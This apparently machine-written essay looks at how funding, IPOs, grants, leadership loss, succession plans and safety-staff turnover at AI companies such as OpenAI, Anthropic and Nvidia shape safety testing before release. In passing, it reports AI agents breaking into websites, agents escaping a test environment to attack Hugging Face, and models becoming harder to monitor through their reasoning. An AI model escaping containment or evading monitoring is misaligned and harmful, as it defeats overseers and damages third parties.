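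A planned listing could hasten a launch because a company about to sell shares wants an impressive new product and rising sales. The listing date can then become a deadline for the model as well. After the listing, investors expect results every quarter, but the company also has to tell them more. OpenAI's finance chief mentioned that people check its balance sheet and that the US financial regulator oversees it. This might discourage some recklessness, but financial auditors don't check whether a company has finished its biological safety tests.

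By late June, OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September he gave a different reason for waiting. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that the company felt no pressure to do so. He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

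His argument makes sense, since a company without public shareholders can postpone a model without risking an immediate drop in its share price. But it was also convenient, because markets were unsettled and SpaceX's shares had risen after it listed and then dropped quickly. Safety and price could both have been reasons for waiting, and an interview can't show how much each mattered.

Raising money privately was also getting harder. In September OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by early November it wanted no more than $20 billion, at $1.25 trillion. HedgeCo's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) relays reports that the company had given investors a deadline at the end of October, that some then reduced their share, and that it had secured about $11 billion. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First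 Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the round was still open and that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, which would have been a tempting time to launch if fundraising regularly pushed the company to release early. This is some evidence that money doesn't strongly affect its release dates. It isn't conclusive, because a company that raised $122 billion in the spring can afford a short delay. Investors may even have found the caution reassuring after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into websites.

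Anthropic is a second case that fits the theory poorly. According to EconoTimes, it had completed its own IPO by 20 November, the month it paused the general release of new advanced models. Disappointing shareholders is especially risky for a newly listed company. But Anthropic had also just received their money, so it may have been under less pressure to impress them than before the listing.

Two cases can't show much either way, and both companies also compete for the same customers and investors. A better test would compare each model's testing schedule with when its developer was raising money. If developers regularly shortened planned tests before a funding round closed, but not at other times, there would be reason to suspect that the need to raise money was the cause. It would also help to know whether a rival had launched something that month.

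### Grants and conference deadlines

A project with no investors or customers can still face a funding cliff when its grant ends. Suppose three university researchers have built a model that predicts how to modify proteins, and their grant ends on 30 June. In May they still need eight weeks to find out whether the model could help someone make a toxin. They have to return any unspent money, and two of them will start other jobs in July.

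They could publish the model on the last day without finishing the test. In Guedj and Scharfstein's rule, A is close to zero for them because an unpublished model earns them nothing and they can't sell it. Their b is large because a published model might help them get their next jobs. If they put the model online for anyone to download, they can't take it back if a later test goes badly.

The end of a grant can just as easily prevent a release as hasten one. If the funder cancels the money before the model works, the team may never finish it. The most dangerous time to lose a grant is probably when the model works and only the safety tests are left. Stopping the money then saves the funder little and removes the people who could have found any problems.

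Conference deadlines are easier to deal with. A researcher who misses one may have to wait months for another suitable conference, so she has a good reason to stop testing and start writing. But unless the conference requires authors to release their models with their papers, she can submit on time, say which safety tests are unfinished, and withhold the model until she has done them.

A grant funder could reduce the pressure by letting researchers spend leftover money on safety tests after the official end date. It could also reserve a few weeks' salary solely for testing. Even two months' pay for three people is little compared with the cost of most research projects, and the researchers would no longer have to choose between publishing an untested model and throwing it away.

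## What happens when a founder or leader is lost, and what can a succession plan do?

A company that loses a leader can also run short of money. Medeiros (2021) found that when a member of a start-up's founding team died prematurely, the company's volume of credit fell by 63% as a result. A year later, its interest rates were about 6 percentage points higher. Lenders had probably become wary, since they would have had little reason to charge more if the companies had simply wanted to borrow less.

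A founder's death could therefore leave an AI start-up suddenly short of money. If the company spends $1 million a month and had expected to borrow $10 million, a 63% cut would mean the loan lasts less than four months instead of ten. The new chief executive might then launch early because the bank lent less, even if she was as careful as the founder.

Researchers have also measured how losing a leader affects sales, profits, survival and scientific output. None of these studies measured safety, so they can show how badly an organisation copes with the loss, but not whether it then cuts its tests.

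### Why researchers study deaths and hospital stays

Boards often replace a leader because the company is already in trouble, so a company that has just lost its leader may do badly for reasons other than the loss. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) found that replacing a founder improved the performance of start-ups funded by venture capital. Start-ups that replaced a founder seemed to do worse in a simple comparison, presumably because investors were replacing founders at start-ups that were already struggling. To separate the effect of replacement from these existing problems, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from joining a rival employer and so affect how easily a start-up can hire an outside executive.

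Nobody chooses when a leader suddenly dies or falls ill, so researchers can estimate the effect of the loss by comparing the company with a similar one whose leader stayed healthy. Suppose sales fall from 100 to 50 at the first company and rise from 100 to 120 at the second. The estimated loss is 70 rather than 50, because the first company would probably have grown too.

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, used this method on 205 Norwegian start-ups whose majority owner had died. The death reduced a company's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled its chance of bankruptcy. Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery, but they saw no sign of one even four or five years later. Their published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. It has more cases partly because it counts anyone who owned at least 10%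 of the company at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, asked whether people below the founders matter too. They followed about 25,000 American start-ups in which a member of the first year's team had died. They counted the team's highest-paid members as founders and the rest as "early joiners".

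Hospital stays allow a different comparison, because the same person runs the company before and after. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (*Do CEOs Matter?*, 2020) matched the health records of Danish chief executives with their companies' accounts. A struggling business might make its leader ill, so they repeated the analysis with only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and the results held. The results also held when they included only the deadliest diseases, which few people would leave untreated while waiting for a quiet period at work.

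*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined what happened to the colleagues of eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57.

| Study | Who was lost | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* | Nearly 1,500 founders | Sales fell by about 60% at larger start-ups; small ones often closed |
| Choi and colleagues | Early joiners | Employment fell by 8% and revenue by 12%, with no recovery after ten years |
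| Bennedsen and colleagues | Chief executives, for ten days in hospital | Operating profitability fell by 5.8% of its average |
| Azoulay and colleagues | 112 star scientists | Each collaborator's output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8%, with no recovery |

The Danish effect is small in absolute terms. A company that usually earned about 8.6% on its assets would earn about 8.1%. But ten days in hospital usually means a much longer absence from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 working days that year, compared with seven for those who weren't hospitalised.

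### Can these results apply to an AI company?

Becker and Hvide compared companies that lost a chief executive who had founded them with companies that lost a hired one. Both had to replace their leader in a hurry, but losing a founder did much more damage, so the disruption of replacing a leader explains only part of the harm. The damage was also greater in industries that, like AI, spend heavily on research and have highly educated founders.

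These findings may not apply to large AI companies, mainly because the companies studied were so small. About four-fifths of those in the 2015 analysis had eight or fewer employees, and Becker and Hvide found no clear effect in the largest fifth. Even the "larger start-ups" in the later version are far smaller than OpenAI. A three-person AI laboratory that loses its founder is in much the same position as these companies, but a laboratory with thousands of employees has many more people who could take over.

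Losing a leader is sometimes beneficial. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that a company's value tends to rise when an old chief executive dies, and concluded that many chief executives reduce their company's value. In science, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published much more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader. An AI founder who dismisses a particular kind of risk might similarly discourage staff from raising it, and they could end up voicing their objections only after the founder is gone.

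### Four ways to move a launch date

A leader who expects to be gone soon may hurry a launch. A founder with a serious diagnosis might want to see her model released, and one who expects the board to dismiss her next month might want to make the decision to release it irreversible. There is no good evidence on how often this happens, partly because of how researchers choose their cases. Azoulay and colleagues began with 248 scientists who had died, then excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. This makes sense for measuring the effect of the loss itself, but it removes the people who had time to hurry.

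The successor may also want a quick success to show staff and investors. This is plausible but untested, and Guenzel and Liu's drug-trial research is weak evidence against it, since new chief executives seemed more willing to abandon a late project.

There is better evidence that losing a key person causes delay. When a star scientist died, output fell most among the collaborators who worked on the most similar topics. The star's connections to the people who award grants made no clear difference. This suggests that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas rather than favours. An AI company that loses its chief scientist may likewise need longer to finish its next model.

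Losing a leader can also leave nobody with the authority to make decisions. While Danish chief executives were ill, their companies invested less and grew more slowly, and the effects on performance were larger where one person held most of the power. Investment may have fallen because nobody else felt entitled to approve big purchases, but the fall is only weak evidence of this, since a less profitable company also has less to invest.

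Losing a leader can slow a project down and still make its release premature. If a chief scientist dies and the loss of their knowledge makes training take six weeks longer, but nobody moves the launch date, the team has six fewer weeks for testing.

### Who would inherit OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders discussed key-person risk in 2017, according to testimony that Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). They were thinking of adding a for-profit company to what was then a non-profit, and Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted complete control of the new company. His co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, and he answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. According to Altman, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying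 so.

Altman had reasons to describe the conversation in a way unfavourable to Musk, since he was giving evidence in a trial against him and both men had wanted to run OpenAI in its early years. He also told the court that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Whatever Musk's exact words, the question was a good one, because a company can have an excellent deputy chief executive and still have no plan for what happens to the founder's voting power, which decides who can dismiss that deputy.

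The company's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, retells the episode from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who drew on interviews with about 260 people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, told Altman by video call that the announcement was about to go out. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him later left.

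In those four days OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives, first Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, who came from outside the company. According to press reports at the time, it also approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who declined. Murati had told the board about problems with Altman's management, yet she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return, and Sutskever signed it too.

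The board had the legal power to replace Altman but hadn't found a successor whom the staff would accept. Under OpenAI's structure, the board was supposed to ensure that the non-profit's mission came before investors' profits, but its formal independence was little use once nearly all the employees threatened to leave.

### When a board can't afford to say no

On 12 November 2026, Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models, announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive for 33 years, had resigned with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive while keeping her old job, and only then did the board begin searching for a permanent successor. Huang had 60 direct reports and no clear heir, according to *Nvidia had no succession plan when Jensen Huang quit* (Tully, 2026).

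According to *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days* (Petrone, 2026), the board's chair told analysts on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. The board had reportedly approached Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, but on 23 November Haas extended his contract there. That same day the directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back, although their investigation was still open.

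Petrone, who coaches chief executives, concludes that nobody can refuse a CEO who can't be replaced. The board may also have had better reasons to reinstate Huang. He had resigned after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), President Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law and saw no security risk in his return. Still, a board with a strong successor could have waited for its own investigators to finish.

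This matters for AI releases because a leader can weaken a safety check without ever leaving. Suppose a chief executive wants to launch a model now and the board would prefer to finish the tests. Let B be the benefit of finishing them, D the cost of the delay, q the chance that the leader resigns if the board refuses, and L what the company would lose if he did. The board should refuse only if:

B > D + q·L

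If B is $50 million, D is $10 million, q is 20% and L is $300 million, refusing costs $70 million on average and the board lets the launch go ahead. If a trained successor reduces L to $100 million, refusing costs $30 million and the board can insist on the tests. A leader who knows the company could manage without him may also be less likely to threaten to resign, which would reduce q.

The argument holds only if the board is more cautious than the leader. A founder may keep asking for another month of testing while the directors worry about revenue. Having a successor ready would then make it easier for them to remove her. An AI company's succession plan should therefore protect the safety decision itself, not just strengthen whoever appoints the chief executive.

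### Illness, and an AI successor

In 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business and was effectively the company's second-in-command, went on medical leave, and Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, took over product leadership. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she became a part-time adviser in July because her chronic illness had worsened. By late August Brockman was running the company day to day, with Altman still chief executive, according to reporting by The Verge cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

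Brockman had been there from the beginning, so OpenAI avoided the frantic search of 2023. But his responsibilities had grown with each of several senior departures that year, making the company more dependent on him. A stand-in works well for a three-month leave. If the absence becomes permanent, the company also needs a backup for the stand-in.

Altman has also spoken of one day handing OpenAI over to an AI model. This may be less far-fetched as a long-term ambition than it sounds, but it would not help if he fell ill next week. An AI chief executive would also be judging whether to release models like itself, or models that might replace it, so the people who approve releases would need to be independent of it and able to switch it off.

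None of these episodes is publicly known to have changed a safety decision. Musk never got the control he wanted, so the question of who would inherit it didn't arise. In 2023 the visible effect on a product was a delay to the GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots that OpenAI had planned to open that November. It opened in January 2024, after OpenAI told developers that unexpected events had kept it busy. In September 2026, when Brockman already had a larger role, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. This one delay is evidence against the idea that a new leader always hurries, though it can't show that the change of leadership had no effect on testing.

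### What an AI succession plan needs

A succession plan states in writing who takes over a role, and with what powers, if its holder leaves or can't act. Most companies' plans mainly cover the chief executive. An AI developer also needs a plan for each person whose judgement a release depends on, such as the head of safety testing, the chair of the internal safety group and whoever can order a model's withdrawal.

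The research gives some support for succession planning below the chief executive. In Denmark, the hospitalisation of another senior manager did about half as much damage as that of the chief executive. In the American start-ups, losing someone from the first year caused a lasting setback, while losing someone hired in the second year caused only a temporary one. It may therefore be most important to have deputies for the people who have been there longest, whatever their job titles.

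A deputy helps most if she is unlikely to be absent at the same time as the person she covers for. Suppose the person who signs off on safety is unavailable one week in ten. If a deputy is absent equally often but for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable about one week in a hundred. If the deputy is also absent for half of the first person's absences, perhaps because they resign together, that rises to one week in twenty. Murati's signature on the letter shows that a deputy can stay loyal to a departing leader. At least one deputy should not owe her position to the person she would replace.

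The deputy for safety should also not be next in line for chief executive. Nvidia's Kress did two jobs at once, which is uncomfortable but manageable when one is finance. If an AI company's head of safety became interim chief executive and kept both roles, she would be approving a launch while also needing it to succeed.

Petrone suggests asking directors to name one person already inside the company who could run it on Monday and whom the top team would follow. At an AI company, it would also be worth asking who could take over safety sign-off on Monday, and whether the engineers would accept that person's refusal to launch.

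#### Limits on an interim leader

An interim leader needs enough power to keep the company running, but some decisions can wait. A sensible rule would let her postpone or withdraw a model on her own authority. She would need the agreement of both the safety deputy and the board to release a model that has crossed a capability threshold, to cut planned tests, or to loosen the safety framework. The rule makes delay easier than release because the company can usually still launch a wrongly delayed model, but may be unable to undo the harm from a wrongly released one.

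A leader who has resigned or knows she is about to leave should need the same two approvals to bring a launch forward. Otherwise the plan would restrain the successor, who may be cautious, but leave the outgoing leader free to rush.

These limits could leave a model that finds security flaws unused for weeks because nobody has appointed a permanent chief executive, so urgent repairs and security fixes need an exception. A limit that expires after 60 days would also create an internal deadline, with everyone preparing to launch on day 61. It would be better to lift the limit once the new leader has read the test results and heard from the people who produced them.

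The plan also has to define when a leader counts as absent. A chief executive may insist from her hospital bed that she is still in charge, and her staff may not want to contradict her. The plan could have the deputy take over after, say, five working days in which the leader can't attend meetings or read reports. The board's chair should decide whether that condition has been met, since neither the leader nor the deputy is neutral.

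#### Rehearsing an absence

A company can most easily test its succession plan by having the leader and the head of safety go away for two weeks, without their phones, while their deputies take a model through its release decision. The company may discover that only one person knows how to interpret a biological test, or that the safety deputy can't open the files. Written notes may solve some of these problems, but they don't give anyone the confidence to stop a launch.

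A rehearsal should therefore include bad news, because one in which every result is good would be misleading. TSB's nine successful rehearsals and partial launches gave its board misplaced confidence, partly because the bank hadn't tested both data centres together. The company could give the safety deputy a failed test result three days before a mock launch and see whether she stops the launch and whether the others obey her.

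There is no direct evidence that these measures work. Bennedsen says the Danish results suggest where contingency plans might help most (INSEAD, 2020), but he and his colleagues didn't compare companies with and without plans. They did check whether a chief executive's earlier illness had left the company better prepared, and found no significant effect. That is a little discouraging, although getting through an illness is different from practising for one.

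Marketplace's *Nvidia did not have a succession plan. Why?* (2026) explains that companies can lack a succession plan because chief executives often resist grooming a successor and boards can become deferential to founders. Petrone adds that boards keep postponing the subject while results are good, without ever deciding to skip it. A fixed annual date for reviewing the plan would be an internal deadline with little risk, because a rushed succession plan is still better than none.

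### Insurance, investors' clauses and Anthropic's trust

Companies and investors already have other ways to protect themselves against the loss of a key person.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-person insurance | The insured person dies or, under some policies, becomes disabled | Pays the company a sum of money | Who decides on releases; usually resignations and dismissals too |
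| Key-person clause in an investment fund | Named managers leave or stop giving the fund enough time | Stops new investments until investors accept a replacement | Who the replacement should be |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing, since it operates all the time | Chooses some of the company's directors | Who runs the company tomorrow morning |

Key-person insurance can replace funding that a company loses when its founder dies or becomes disabled. The start-up whose lenders cut its loan by 63% is $6.3 million short, and a policy for that amount would restore its ten months of runway. It could then finish its safety tests even if its lenders had lost confidence in it. The payment can't replace what the founder knew, and it may take months to arrive. Insurance would not have helped OpenAI in 2023, because the board fired Altman and these policies don't normally cover dismissal.

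The key-person clause used by investment funds is a closer model for a safety plan. Investors often choose a private fund because they trust two or three specific managers. Under the clause, if those managers leave, the fund keeps managing its existing investments but can't make new ones until the investors agree on what to do. An AI company could copy this by keeping its existing models running and pausing major releases until the board has confirmed who is responsible for safety.

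The effect of losing a founder depends on what stops when they leave. If an investor's contract lets it withhold the next payment when the founder leaves, the start-up could lose funding just after losing its leader. The remaining staff would have to impress the investor quickly, and a launch is an obvious way to do that. A founder negotiating such a contract could ask the investor to keep paying for safety testing during the search for a successor.

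Anthropic's trust addresses the longer-term problem of who chooses the board that appoints the chief executive. The company said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the board. They also choose their own successors, so control of those seats doesn't pass to a founder's children or depend on a founder staying alive. This arrangement is a better answer to the question Musk was asked in 2017 than the one he reportedly gave.

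However, OpenAI's directors also had a mission to put before profits and the power to dismiss their chief executive, and they gave way within four days. Independent trustees can appoint a board that wants to refuse a dangerous launch, but the directors still need someone who can run the company if the leader quits over the refusal. The trust would be much stronger if Anthropic's directors had already seen that person do the job for two weeks.

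## What is lost when safety staff leave, and how much can documentation preserve?

When the head of safety testing returns from a two-week rehearsal of her absence, she can answer any questions her deputy got stuck on. If she has resigned, the company may have only what her colleagues remember and what she wrote down. Software researchers measure a project's exposure to such losses by its truck factor, the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before the project lacked the knowledge to continue.

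### Calculating a truck factor

In 1994 a US government employee asked on the mailing list for the Python programming language what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, suddenly died. People at a meeting had just objected to using Python because it depended so heavily on him. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this story and proposes a way to calculate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose loss would stall it, from the project's records.

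Their method first works out who knows each file. It gives every developer who has worked on a file this score:

3.293 + 1.098·F + 0.164·D − 0.321·ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. D is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and A is the number others have made. Anyone whose score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score counts as an author of the file. Suppose Dana created a file and changed it four times, and Eli has since changed it 12 times. Dana scores 4.22 and Eli 4.74, so both are authors.

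The method then removes the person who is an author of the most files and checks whether the others still cover at least half of the files. It repeats this until they cover less than half. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

Suppose an AI company's safety tests consist of five files.

| File | Authors |
|---|---|
| Biological test | Dana |
| Hacking test | Dana |
| Scoring program | Dana, Eli |
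| Deception test | Eli |
| Report generator | Farah |

Dana goes first because she is an author of three files. Eli and Farah still cover three of the five (60%), so Eli goes next. That leaves Farah, who covers only one (20%), so the truck factor is two. If Eli had never learned the scoring program, Dana's departure alone would have reduced coverage to 40%, and the truck factor would have been one.

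A truck factor of two is less safe than it sounds. If Dana leaves, nobody understands the biological test, and a release may depend on that test. The method counts every file equally, and some developers Avelino and colleagues surveyed objected to this. An AI company would do better to count how many people can both run each test and interpret the result. Any test with only one such person is a weak point, whatever the average across tests.

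Truck factor estimates can also be wildly wrong. The estimate for Homebrew, a program for installing other software, fell from 250 to two when the researchers excluded thousands of small installation recipes. A developer of another project pointed out that even the original author has to read old enough code as if it were new. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines a newer problem. When an AI tool writes a file, the records may credit the person who submitted it, even if she never really understood it.

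Of 133 popular open-source projects, 34% had a truck factor of one and another 31% had a truck factor of two. Linux had the highest, at 57. The researchers asked developers whether losing the people counted in the truck factor would put their project in trouble, and in 53% of the clear answers the developers at least partly agreed. Most of those who disagreed expected somebody else to take over.

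### When the main developers leave

Two larger studies suggest that this expectation is often wrong. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) looked for projects that had lost all their truck-factor developers. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work with many more projects, including less popular ones.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
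|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all main developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Of those, found a new main developer | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |

The large gap in the second row probably comes partly from the definitions. In the 2019 study, a developer had abandoned a project if her last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one, so a project didn't count as abandoned if its only developer stopped and nobody else touched the code. Nourry and colleagues counted any developer who had made no changes for a year, which would include one who had finished the program. The true rate of harmful abandonment probably lies between the two figures.

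A year of inactivity doesn't always mean that someone has left for good. About 18% of the main developers in the 2019 study had at some point returned after a break of more than a year.

In most of the 128 projects that recovered, a single new person had stepped in, usually within a year. In 52% of them, all the new main developers had contributed to the project before the loss. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of these successors. About half had taken over because they used the software themselves. When asked what had helped, they most often mentioned friendly, active owners or members. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code.

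An AI company can hire a replacement, so these survival rates don't apply to it directly. One developer in the 2016 survey made the same point about his project, whose staff were paid. But an AI company could easily run into the access problem, since it restricts who can see its most dangerous test materials. A successor who appears within a year may also arrive too late for a launch that is six weeks away.

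In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects*, Mockus (2010) studied a large software project and found that customers were more likely to report defects when people had recently left the organisation. But people may also leave because a product is already in trouble, and a single project can't show how common the pattern is.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby et al., 2016) measured how many files were left with nobody who knew them when developers departed. It studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya, using methods from banking for estimating financial losses. The worst losses in the projects' histories were more than three times the average, and simulated losses could be more than five times the average. A project that typically lost ten files in a period would need to prepare for losing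 30, and perhaps 50.

Simple truck factor estimates exaggerated the danger in these projects, probably because they are calculated as if the most knowledgeable people leave first. In the five-file example, if one person chosen at random left, an average of 1.3 files would have no author, compared with two if Dana left. But safety staff don't leave at random. Several may resign over the same decision, or a company may dismiss several in the same week.

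Rigby and colleagues also tried to reduce losses by recommending a successor for each developer, based on whose work was most closely related. Their method picked the most suitable person 34% to 48% of the time, and having successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%. This gain is modest, since someone who has worked on neighbouring files still has a lot to learn.

### An overstretched maintainer

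A project can be in danger long before its only expert leaves. For years, the volunteer Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems, largely alone. In 2022 he wrote that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Several people, who may have been an attacker's accomplices, complained about his slow progress and urged him to share the work.

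A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending helpful changes since 2021 and had gradually taken over much of the maintenance. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden way for attackers to break into computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March because logging in took about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux users hadn't yet received the new versions.

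Adding a second maintainer nearly caused a disaster, though it should have made the project safer. Collin needed help too badly to be selective and had little time to check his helper's work. An AI company can at least check who its employees are, but if it has only one exhausted expert on biological tests, it may accept a replacement, or the replacement's changes to the tests, with too little scrutiny.

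### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI's safety staff have attracted more press coverage than any other AI company's. In April 2025, Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, traced the early changes to that staff, and later news reports cover the rest.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | OpenAI creates the Preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry |
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands Superalignment, and both its leaders leave |
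| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaces Mądry |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns, and OpenAI disbands his AGI Readiness team |
| March 2025 | Candela moves to a different job at OpenAI |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI disbands the Mission Alignment team |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under research and reorganises Preparedness |

The Superalignment team was meant to work out how to build AI smarter than people without losing control of it. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Brundage's team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, and he concluded that neither was ready.

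OpenAI set up its Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks before public release, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, which makes it the team most relevant to release decisions. Its first two heads each lasted less than a year, but both stayed at the company. Mądry moved to research on AI reasoning, and Candela became, in his own words, an "intern" on a healthcare team. Their successors could therefore have asked them questions, which is a big advantage over a resignation. However, a former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

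After Candela's move, OpenAI said it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put all the governance under its Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A planned rotation also forces the outgoing chair to hand over the job while she is still around. If her successor can't follow the records, the company finds out when she can still explain them.

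OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which sat above this group, also changed quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI put five senior technical staff on the committee alongside board members. Eleven months later, only two of the five still had the same or similar roles at the company.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left after two years in the post. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

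Accounts differ on what happened to Preparedness at the end of that month. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

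OpenAI denied the Financial Times's report, but the newspaper didn't withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. It also said it had made a single leadership change (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*).

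The two accounts mostly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether those people still form a team. This difference matters. Suppose a model scores just below the danger level in both biology and hacking, and behaves strangely in both tests. Two specialists in different teams might each decide that their own result is acceptable, while someone who saw both might ask for another week. Jain could play this role if the specialists bring her their results. But she had been in charge of safety systems for only a few weeks, so she would have depended heavily on what they chose to tell her.

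Brockman's argument also has some merit. A biologist who works alongside the people training a model may learn about a problem months earlier than one in a separate department. But she may also find it harder to tell her closest colleagues that their model isn't ready.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

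*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct but didn't publish the details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

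The three gave a longer account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's working norms. By their account, Wang was given access to the executive's email for recruiting and asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents with outsiders and kept his managers informed.

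Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing the evidence from its investigation. The researchers want their reputations back and OpenAI wants to justify its decision, so both have reasons to leave things out. The disagreement most relevant to documentation is about the rules themselves. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says that those for the investigation "were being developed in real time". If OpenAI had a dated, written rule about what Korbak could tell METR, producing it would settle much of the argument. If it had none, the next person to deal with METR would have to guess what they were allowed to say.

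The researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with outside testers. That doesn't seem to have happened in general, since in November the company described its new arrangement with four outside organisations. The researchers also feared that the remaining staff would be afraid to speak up, which is much harder to check because frightened employees rarely say so in public.

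Whoever was at fault, the dismissals left very little time for a handover. Korbak says that after a meeting with the head of safety, a guard took his badge and walked him out. He had been investigating why the newest models were becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. A company that no longer trusts an employee has good reasons to cut off his access at once, but his successor then has to rely on notes he wrote before anyone knew he was leaving.

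### Departures and releases

Safety staff leave other companies too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. In early October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

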